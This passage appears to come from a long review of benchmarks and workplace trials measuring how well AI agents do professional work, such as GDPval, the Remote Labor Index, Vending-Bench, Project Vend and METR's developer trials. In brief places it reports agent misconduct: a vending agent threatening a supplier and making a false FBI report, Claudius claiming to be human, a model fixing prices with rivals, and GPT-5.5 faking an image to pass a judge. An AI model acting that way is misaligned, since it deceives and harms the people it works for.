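A thousand clerks would usually make more varied mistakes than a thousand copies of one AI system, because clerks differ in training, habits and how well they slept. By contrast, many of Waymo's driverless cars had the same problem at once in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. So many cars asked remote staff for confirmation that the requests piled up and cars stood still at intersections.

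People's errors aren't fully independent either, since a badly designed form can mislead everyone who fills it in. Swain and Guttmann's handbook of human reliability analysis (1983), written for the US nuclear regulator, gives a formula for dependence between operators. Suppose each operator would miss a fault with probability N when working independently. If the two are highly dependent and the first misses the fault, the probability that the second also misses it rises to (1 + N)/2. When N is 1%, two independent operators would both miss one fault in 10,000, and two highly dependent operators would both miss about one in 200.

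An AI model used to check another may miss errors that both make, and choosing a checker from a different company is only a partial remedy. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one of their datasets, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A human checker is more likely to make different mistakes, but is probably also more likely to get tired.

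Uniform errors are easier to find and fix. An engineer who finds a fault in one copy of a system has found it in all of them, and a single update can remove it everywhere, whereas an employer has to retrain people one at a time. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin recorded about 20 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses. Waymo updated its whole fleet, but the district reported more violations afterwards, and in December the company issued a formal software recall.

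The advantage is greatest for errors that recur every time. If an agent always fails on gift-card refunds, an engineer can reproduce the failure, change the system and confirm the fix. If it fails on a random fifth of requests, a failed request will probably succeed when the engineer retries it. A thousand copies of such an agent would all have the same weakness, and it would be no easier to find.

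## Tests on the work of paid professionals

Researchers wrote most of the tasks in the tests so far. Since 2025, several groups have instead collected assignments from people's jobs. A professional supplies a finished piece of work and the instructions and files that came with it. An AI system then produces its own version from the same instructions and files. Experts, or people standing in for the client, judge the result, usually by comparing it with the professional's.

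Human judges can score work that a program can't easily check, such as a floor plan or a sales presentation. But the score depends heavily on what the judges have to decide. In autumn 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39% when experts compared its work with a professional's, but it completed only 1.7% of freelance projects well enough for a client to accept.

### GDPval

The 39% comes from *GDPval*, a test by OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and within them 44 mainly digital occupations that account for a large share of wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks.

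The paper gives the average time for these tasks as seven hours in its introduction, but its tables show 8.6 hours for the full set and 9.5 hours for the 220 tasks in the main comparison. The medians are only four and five hours, because a few very long tasks raise the averages.

For each of the 220 tasks, experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled versions by a professional and by AI models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which version came from a model, because Grok's versions occasionally included its name. Two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, so taste probably had some influence.

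Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated better than or as good as the professional's. OpenAI has since reported higher rates for its own models, including 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Newer models don't always do better on this kind of work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, ranks models against each other on an adapted version of the test, and GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's about 44% of the time.

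Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by trying a model first and redoing the task if the result wasn't good enough. If the model takes time M, the review takes time R, the expert alone would need time H, and the model's win rate is w, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

An expert working alone took 404 minutes on average, reviewing the model's output took 109 minutes, and GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes. If the expert has to redo 61% of the tasks, the expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times as fast as the expert, but using it would have saved the expert only about 11% of the time. With these review times, a model needs a win rate of about 28% to save any time. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so using it would have slowed the expert down.

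The calculation leaves out the cost of severe mistakes. Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of its versions catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. They rated about another 26% unfit for use, but preferred GPT-5's version to the professional's in 23% of cases. If the sample is typical, about one in 55 of all GPT-5's deliverables was catastrophic. By the paper's figures, using GPT-5 saved about $55 per task, so these mistakes would cancel the saving if each cost about $3,000 and the reviewer missed them all.

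The tasks are also tidier than most office work, because the instructions were complete and the models submitted their work once, with no chance to ask questions or respond to comments. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where in the files to find certain data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

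### The Remote Labor Index

The freelance projects come from a test by the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects cover fields including animation, architecture, game development and data analysis. Professionals took a median of 11.5 hours per project, and the median cost was $200. The means were 28.9 hours and $633.

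Three evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the professional's. The AI deliverable passed if a majority judged that it met the client's brief at least as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, although high agreement is easy to reach when almost every deliverable fails.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. These were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total of about $144,000, so they were cheaper than average. The agents did best at editing audio, making logos and advertisements, writing reports, and programming interactive charts.

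Mazeika and colleagues also examined the evaluators' reasons in about 400 assessments. Many deliverables had more than one problem.

| Problem | Share of AI deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupted files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between parts | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, or showed a house that looked different from one view to the next. A human freelancer would notice most of these faults by looking at the file, but the agents often couldn't check their own work.

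By mid-2026, the best score was still 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI, who worked on the test, said she "wouldn't expect to see a rapid jump", according to HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*. In July, however, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give Claude Fable 5's score as 16.1%.

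The models account for only part of this increase, because the testers also improved the harness. Agents could now use more than 30 professional applications and work on a project for up to 24 hours. A second agent criticised each deliverable, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. If every Fable 5 run had used the full $150, each accepted project would have cost about $950 in computing, more than the average professional's fee. The actual cost was lower because most runs stayed under the limit. However, a client would also have to pay someone to check the deliverables, since only one in six was acceptable.

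AI systems can't yet do that checking reliably. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was malformed. Spotting this required opening and inspecting the 3D file, which AI judges do badly for the same reason that AI workers do.

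### The Berkeley exam and the forecast behind it

Researchers led by the University of California, Berkeley, built a test to check the forecast that AI agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Yiyou Sun, one of the test's main authors, said there were "predictions everywhere" to that effect, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,490 tasks from more than 250 experts in 55 fields, based on projects that had taken the experts days or weeks. Programs do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with the expert's. In many tasks, the agent has to pass a basic check before it can earn any credit. For example, an agent gets zero if its instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with the workpiece, however precise the rest of the design is.

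In July 2026, PYMNTS reported that the best agent, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, completed 26.2% of the assignments and 8.6% of the hardest ones. In a later version of the paper, the same agent completed 24.0% overall and none of the hardest 38. A few other agents each completed one of those 38 (2.6%). On the easiest group, Codex had an average score of 64.7% but fully completed only 38.1% of the assignments, so it got many of the others partly right.

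PYMNTS attributes the failures to agents losing track in long sequences of steps. Sun and colleagues' results suggest a different cause for Claude Opus 4.7, the only model whose failures they classified. About three quarters of its failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they interpret as a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents also tended to write improvised scripts where an expert would use software made for the job.

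Agents with these results are far from surpassing people in almost all jobs, but the results can't refute a forecast that runs to the end of 2027. The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a low score can rise. The exam also measures agents against the work of the expert who set the task. A second expert might fail some of the same checks, so a competent professional would not necessarily score 100%.

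### The MIT study of short written tasks

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered many more kinds of work, but used much smaller tasks. The MIT FutureTech group began with O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. GPT-4 selected the tasks where a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then turned them into scenarios of about 150 words, each containing all the necessary information. 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 responded in up to 700 words.

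People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A 7 meant a manager would find the answer minimally sufficient without edits. In the revised study, which Mertens and colleagues released in July 2026, 60% of more than 60,000 ratings were 7 or higher. The share ranged from 50% for legal work to 69% for the written part of installation, maintenance and repair.

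The study's title refers to two ways AI could improve. If success falls steeply as tasks get longer, progress resembles a crashing wave. Within a short time, models go from nearly always failing at tasks of a given length to nearly always succeeding, and the people who do those tasks get little warning. If success depends only weakly on length, progress resembles a rising tide, and results on short and long tasks improve together.

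The ratings fit a rising tide, with newer models improving by similar amounts on short and long tasks. Making a task ten times as long lowers a 60% success rate to about 53%. The slope that Mertens and colleagues calculated from METR's data would lower it to about 34%.

A flat curve also makes the time horizon a misleading measure of progress. When success hardly depends on task length, a small improvement in the success rate greatly lengthens the horizon. The length of task that leading models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a shorter doubling time than in METR's trend, but their failure rate took between 2.2 and 2.8 years to halve. The researchers therefore prefer to track success rates.

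The flatness may partly come from the design. A worker might say a task takes a week, but the model only had to write about a page, which may not contain a week's work. The researchers argue that the 700-word limit should have hurt the longer tasks most, which would make the curve steeper. They also calculate that workers' time estimates would have to be wrong by a typical factor of 5.5 to explain the gap with METR. But neither argument rules out that the answers covered only part of the job workers had in mind.

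In March 2026, the first version of the study projected that models would succeed at most text-based tasks 80–95% of the time by 2029. The July revision projects 88–97% by 2030. Both ranges are for minimally sufficient work. For superior work, the revised range is 78–91%. The projection assumes that the odds of success keep growing by the same factor each year, so the success rate rises more slowly as it approaches 100%. Tripling the odds raises success from 50% to 75%, but tripling them again raises it only to 90%. Near-perfect results at the quality of an average worker would take until about 2035.

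This projection extends a trend from about 15 months of model releases by more than four years. Mertens and colleagues call their estimates an upper bound because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow. The projection also covers only ability, not the cost of gathering the information that the scenarios supplied.

### Why the results differ so much

| Test | What the AI delivers | How judges decide | Median human time | Result |
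|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Documents, spreadsheets, slides and other files | Experts choose between the AI's and the professional's version | 5 hours | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1, 2025) |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects | Evaluators ask whether a client would accept the work and whether it is as good as the professional's | 11.5 hours | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5, July 2026) |
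| Agents' Last Exam | Finished files, often from specialist software | Mostly programs, using an expert's version as the reference | Not given; hours to weeks | 24.0% (GPT-5.5 in Codex, 2026) |
| Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides | Written answers of up to 700 words | Workers rate whether a manager would accept the answer unedited | 2.75 hours | 60% (average of 41 models from 2023–2025) |

Differences between the models aren't the main reason for the gaps between rows. The same model, GPT-5.2, won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons on GDPval but completed 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

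Choosing between two versions of a document is different from deciding whether to pay for a finished project. An expert may prefer the AI's version of a report because it is clearer, even if it contains a mistake, particularly if the other version has one too. A client who ordered a conference programme, a floor plan and a one-minute video won't pay in full if the video stops after eight seconds. If a project has five parts, each with an independent 48% chance of being good enough, the whole project will be acceptable only about 2.5% of the time. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example shows how a model can do well on single documents and still complete almost no projects acceptably.

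The kind of work also matters. GDPval includes some video, audio and design files, but the Remote Labor Index depends on them far more. On that index, the agents succeeded mostly at writing, images, sound and code, which current models handle well. They had more trouble with buildings, games and animations, where they would have had to view or try out the result to find its faults.

Task length does not consistently predict how well the models do. Projects in the Remote Labor Index take about twice as long as GDPval tasks, and on GDPval the models did worse as tasks got longer. But within the Remote Labor Index, success was flat or rose slightly with the time the professional had needed. A trained musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the models still can't do it, while they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

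Even the ranking of the models changes from test to test. Fable 5 completed more than twice as many freelance projects as GPT-5.5, but on the Berkeley exam it scored 22.0% in Anthropic's own harness, compared with 24.0% for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

All four tests supply the information needed for the task, so missing context can't explain the gaps. Supplying it also makes the tests easier than the jobs they represent. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as it improves on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. But they argue that even high scores wouldn't mean that AI could take over whole digital professions, because the tasks are too self-contained. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require working in a team or talking to the client, which a freelance designer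 may need to do both to find out what the client wants and to revise the work.

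## Long projects with open-ended goals

A freelance project ends when the client accepts it, but a shop manager has to keep deciding what to stock and what to charge, and a bad order in March can leave too little cash for a good one in May. Since 2025, researchers have put AI agents in charge of shops and research projects for days, weeks or months. These trials can reveal problems that a five-hour task can't, such as an agent losing track of a rule it made months earlier. However, they are slow and expensive, and most consist of only one or a few runs. People rarely do the same job for comparison, and companies choose which cases to publicise.

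### A simulated vending machine

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The two founded Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents on running businesses. Each agent began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It searched for products, ordered them from suppliers by email, set prices and told a second agent when to restock the machine. A formula calculated sales from the price, the variety of products, the weather and the day of the week. Each step was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages. The score was the agent's final cash plus the value of its unsold stock.

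Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 and o3-mini averaged $907. The human baseline was one person, who finished with $844 after playing for five hours and getting through only 67 simulated days. Because o3-mini kept selling for 86 days on average, its $63 lead doesn't mean it ran the business better. Every model also had runs that went badly wrong, and Sonnet's worst ended with $476.

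Many of the failures began when the agent tried to restock on the morning of the delivery date given in a supplier's email, before the goods had arrived. When the restock failed, the agent treated it as a crisis instead of checking again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet declared the business closed, then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier daily threats over goods that had in fact arrived, and demanded more than $30,000. After a similar mistake, o3-mini began typing out the names of its tools instead of using them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages.

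A full memory doesn't explain these breakdowns. The agents could see only the most recent part of their history and any notes they had saved, but Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its memory had filled up. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see more of its history. Backlund and Petersson did not test whether the cause was the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, but it may be, since an agent whose recent messages are full of alarm may be more likely to write another.

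Vending-Bench 2, a harder version, runs for a simulated year and adds hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. By July, Claude Opus 5 led with $11,182, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. That is about 18% of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong strategy could earn, though the estimate does not come from a person's run.

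A low balance isn't always a sign of poor management. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 earned less than earlier models but also behaved less deceptively. In a version where agents compete and can email each other, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An employer would not want an agent that raises profits by fixing prices. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, argues that final balances reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed, and also scores how well the agent runs each site.

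### Shops with real customers

Anthropic and Andon Labs also tried this with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the first of two phases, an agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Staff talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

In the second phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. It also had to look up the cost and delivery time before quoting a price, a simple procedure that Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more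 realistic.

Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, to set targets and stop Claudius from giving things away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same model, so Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius.

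The model, the tools and the instructions all changed during the trial, and the staff grew tired of haggling, so the profits can't show how much any one change contributed. Claudius also remained easy to mislead. It nearly agreed to a contract on future onion prices that a 1958 US law forbids, and it offered an employee a security job below minimum wage. When Anthropic let journalists at *The Wall Street Journal* test the system, they persuaded it to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

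Since April 2026, a Claude-based agent called Luna has run a shop in San Francisco for Andon Labs, with human employees and a budget of $100,000. According to etailment's German report *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), about $60,000 was left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, and Luna's use of Claude had cost about the same. Rent of $7,500 a month would add $37,500 in costs over that period. A human manager might also have lost money in the first five months, and Andon Labs has no second shop for comparison.

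Luna's handling of staff is easier to judge. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened and then lost track of it. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, but Luna, which still had the policy on file, recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to search its memory for existing policies. Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner.

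### Why spending more on an agent brings less and less

Budgets matter in open-ended projects because someone has to decide when to stop. METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. On the NanoGPT speedrun, Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300.

With that budget, both Opus 4.8 and a person would make training about 1.3% faster. With $10,000, a person would make it about 4% faster, based on METR's estimate of $2,500 per 1%, while Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. Human progress on the speedrun had been roughly proportional to the hours people spent on it, but the newer models gained roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. Going from $5,000 to $10,000 therefore helped them about as much as going from $1,000 to $2,000.

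METR (2026) explains this by comparing improvements to apples on a tree. An agent quickly picks the ones within its reach, and more spending then brings little because the rest are too high. Running it again doesn't double the harvest, because it can reach only the same branches. In the speedrun, the agents mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, largely permutations of the same few. The human contributors more often changed the model's design or the software around it, and one told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

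The project's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and about half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rejected changes worked only because they were tailored to the contest's exact target.

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work. If a 1% gain cost a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The comparison counts only labour for people but includes computing for agents, and computing made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a more efficient harness would make the agents cheaper but would not help them find many more improvements. METR did not test people working with agents, and The Decoder points out that the comparison also leaves out newer models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

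### Research questions without a known answer

The speedrun has a clear goal. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions where part of the work is deciding what would count as a good answer. They used the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. One was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles its training data.

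Claude Opus 4.8 had six days per question, $3,000 for its own running costs and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors graded its papers as they would conference submissions. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, except that the researchers had to fix one bug in the harness. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and most of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

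The agents' ideas also started well, and the authors recognised hypotheses similar to their own early ones. But the agents dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers rejected the agents' drafts and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although they could have started again. They spent less than half of the $3,000, and both papers exceeded their page limit.

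A second run of the data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, had similar problems, so the failures were not limited to one model or harness, although this agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Nobody gave human researchers the same six days, and the original authors had worked on their papers for months. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, because they didn't use all the time they had.

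The graders co-authored the study, had already answered the questions in their own way, and knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The group released the reviews, along with logs and other material from the runs, so that others could check the verdicts.

### The port of Bun

A much larger project succeeded at about the same time. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using AI agents to translate Bun, a set of tools he created for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

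The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* At one stage, 64 of them worked in parallel, and each change went through two reviews for faults before it was added. The resulting code did not yet compile into a runnable program, and agents fixed the roughly 1,600 errors in about 12 hours. The whole project took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges developers. *The Rustification of Bun* quotes Sumner's estimate that a small team of engineers would have needed a full year.

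The old program settled most of the questions that the research agents had to answer for themselves. It specified what every part of the new one should do, so nobody had to decide which features to build. It also divided the work into pieces that agents could translate in parallel. The compiler listed errors for the agents to fix one by one. Bun's test suite, with a million checks, didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the same tests could show whether the Rust version behaved like the original.

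Sumner also supervised the agents closely. In a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), he says he spent most of the 11 days reading the agents' output, looking for bugs and having Claude change the process that produced them. Until a high share of the tests began to pass, he had not expected the port to work.

Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the Rust version since June, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy. But Sumner works for Anthropic, which sells the model, and the year of human work is his estimate. One success also doesn't show how often such projects fail, and companies have little reason to publicise ports they abandon.

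### Frequent checks and the choice of direction

Across these cases, agents did best when they could check their progress often and worst when they had to decide what was worth doing. The research trial is the best evidence, because the same agents, with the same tools and supervision, were good at the engineering but bad at choosing a direction. METR's judgement tests also support this, since its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

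Frequent feedback isn't enough, though. The speedrun agents could time their program as often as they liked, the vending agents could check their bank balance every day, and the research agents received reviews of every draft. A compiler error usually points to the faulty line and a failed test identifies the behaviour to restore, but when a balance falls or a draft is rejected, the agent must work out both the cause and a better plan.

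Comparisons between the projects are much weaker evidence. The Bun port used a stronger model than the research trial, cost 55 times the $3,000 allowed for running each research agent, and had an expert correcting its course throughout. Any of these could explain part of the difference. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't try Fable 5 on their questions because Anthropic limits what it can do in frontier AI research. A fairer comparison would use the same model, budget and daily supervision for a port and a research question, and have people attempt the research question in the same number of days.

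## Records and trials from workplaces

Sumner's estimate that the agents saved a year of work on the Bun port is a guess, because nobody also did the port without AI for comparison. Randomised trials provide a comparison by choosing at random which people or tasks get AI.

### Developers who were slower than they thought

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind in the first half of 2025. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs, and each task took about two hours. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI, usually the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

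Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output.

The trial covered people who knew large projects well, so it is weak evidence about newcomers or later models. Earlier studies of older AI tools found productivity gains. Cui, Demirer and colleagues combined three randomised trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error, and less experienced developers gained the most. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Workers with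 the assistant resolved about 15% more issues per hour, and again it was mainly the less experienced who improved.

METR's finding about self-reports applies more widely than its finding of a 19% slowdown. The developers misjudged their own time saving by 39 percentage points, even though they had just done the work. Surveys that ask staff how much faster AI makes them therefore need a check against something other than memory.

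METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included a small slowdown. METR still believes that newer models speed developers up materially, because some developers refused to take part, or withheld tasks, when they expected AI to help.

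Suppose AI halves the time a developer needs for five of her ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five. If she keeps the first five out of the trial to avoid having to do them without AI, the trial will measure no time saved.

Developers had also begun to run several agents at once, which makes the time per task hard to interpret. A developer who works on three tasks in parallel may take three hours on each instead of two. Each task then looks slower, but all three are finished in three hours instead of six. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and has been looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of the records that coding agents leave.

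### OpenAI's record of its own agents

The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports an analysis in which an AI classifier examined coding-agent sessions from the company's research staff. The analysis grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. In the preceding six months, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

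The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. The estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rates also differ greatly by kind of task. Two of the figures below come from a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

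| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

These are real assignments, which the benchmarks in earlier sections lack. But if the November edition also excludes uncertain outcomes, the true success rate could be quite different from the reported one. For example, if 35% of tasks clearly succeeded, 40% clearly failed and 25% were unclear, the reported rate would be 47%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%.

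OpenAI also warns that some of the improvement may come from changes in what staff delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). For example, if monitoring rose from 10% to 40% of tasks and the rest were inference code, the average success rate would rise from 30% to 47% even if the models didn't improve. Between January and August, staff greatly increased their use of agents for monitoring and technical help, where agents do best. But they also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which would hide some of the models' progress. The published figures don't separate the two effects.

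At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI per day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The median would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, so few other employers could afford to work this way at list prices. Agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day.

OpenAI's staff still value the agents highly. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep them. The choice was hypothetical, and METR's first trial is a reason not to use it to estimate how much the agents speed up work.

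Staff were more reserved about the agents' ideas. They credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Some researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Those who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still attributed every idea they named to people.

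### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

According to Naam, Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, but it covered only one period. He used both companies' records to calculate the 80% horizons mentioned earlier, which were nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI.

He compares them with benchmark-based estimates of about six and nine hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Those estimates assume that the 80% horizon doubles with every five extra points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as was roughly true of the models METR has measured.

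The gap matters less if it stays constant. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, real work would trail the benchmark estimate by about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table below uses METR's S-shaped curve, with typical task lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours for the two ranges.

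| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Calculated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| Calculated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon barely grows, as Naam says, but the 50% horizon doubles every five months, not much slower than on METR's tasks. Agents seem to be getting better at long assignments without becoming much more dependable on short ones, which suggests that "growing more slowly" describes their reliability better than their ability. The calculation uses only two points per month, so it is uncertain, especially for the 80% horizon, which lies far below both ranges.

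Naam's correction for ambiguous or impossible requests also covers faults in the agents' tools, and he reports that the uncertainty hardly affects his conclusions. The same rough calculation supports him. If one in ten October requests had been impossible, the 80% horizon on the others would be 26 minutes instead of 16. With one in five impossible, it would be 44 minutes, still far below nine hours.

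Insiders' speed could explain much more. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* discusses a 5- to 18-fold difference in speed between people who know a project and people who don't. METR's task times come from people new to the task. If OpenAI's classifier estimated how long one of the company's own researchers would need, this difference alone would shrink a 33-fold gap to a two- to sevenfold one. If it estimated how long a skilled outsider would need, the gap would remain. OpenAI's description of its September method refers only to the time "a human" would take.

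Naam acknowledges that the forecasters he criticises had warned of such a gap, but he thinks it is much larger than they allowed for. The exact factor of 33 is uncertain because both sides of the comparison rest on estimated human times.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Success on individual assignments doesn't show whether a company as a whole makes faster progress. METR investigated this at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published its report on 5 November. It had access to test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys. It also held about 15 interviews, according to extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors.)

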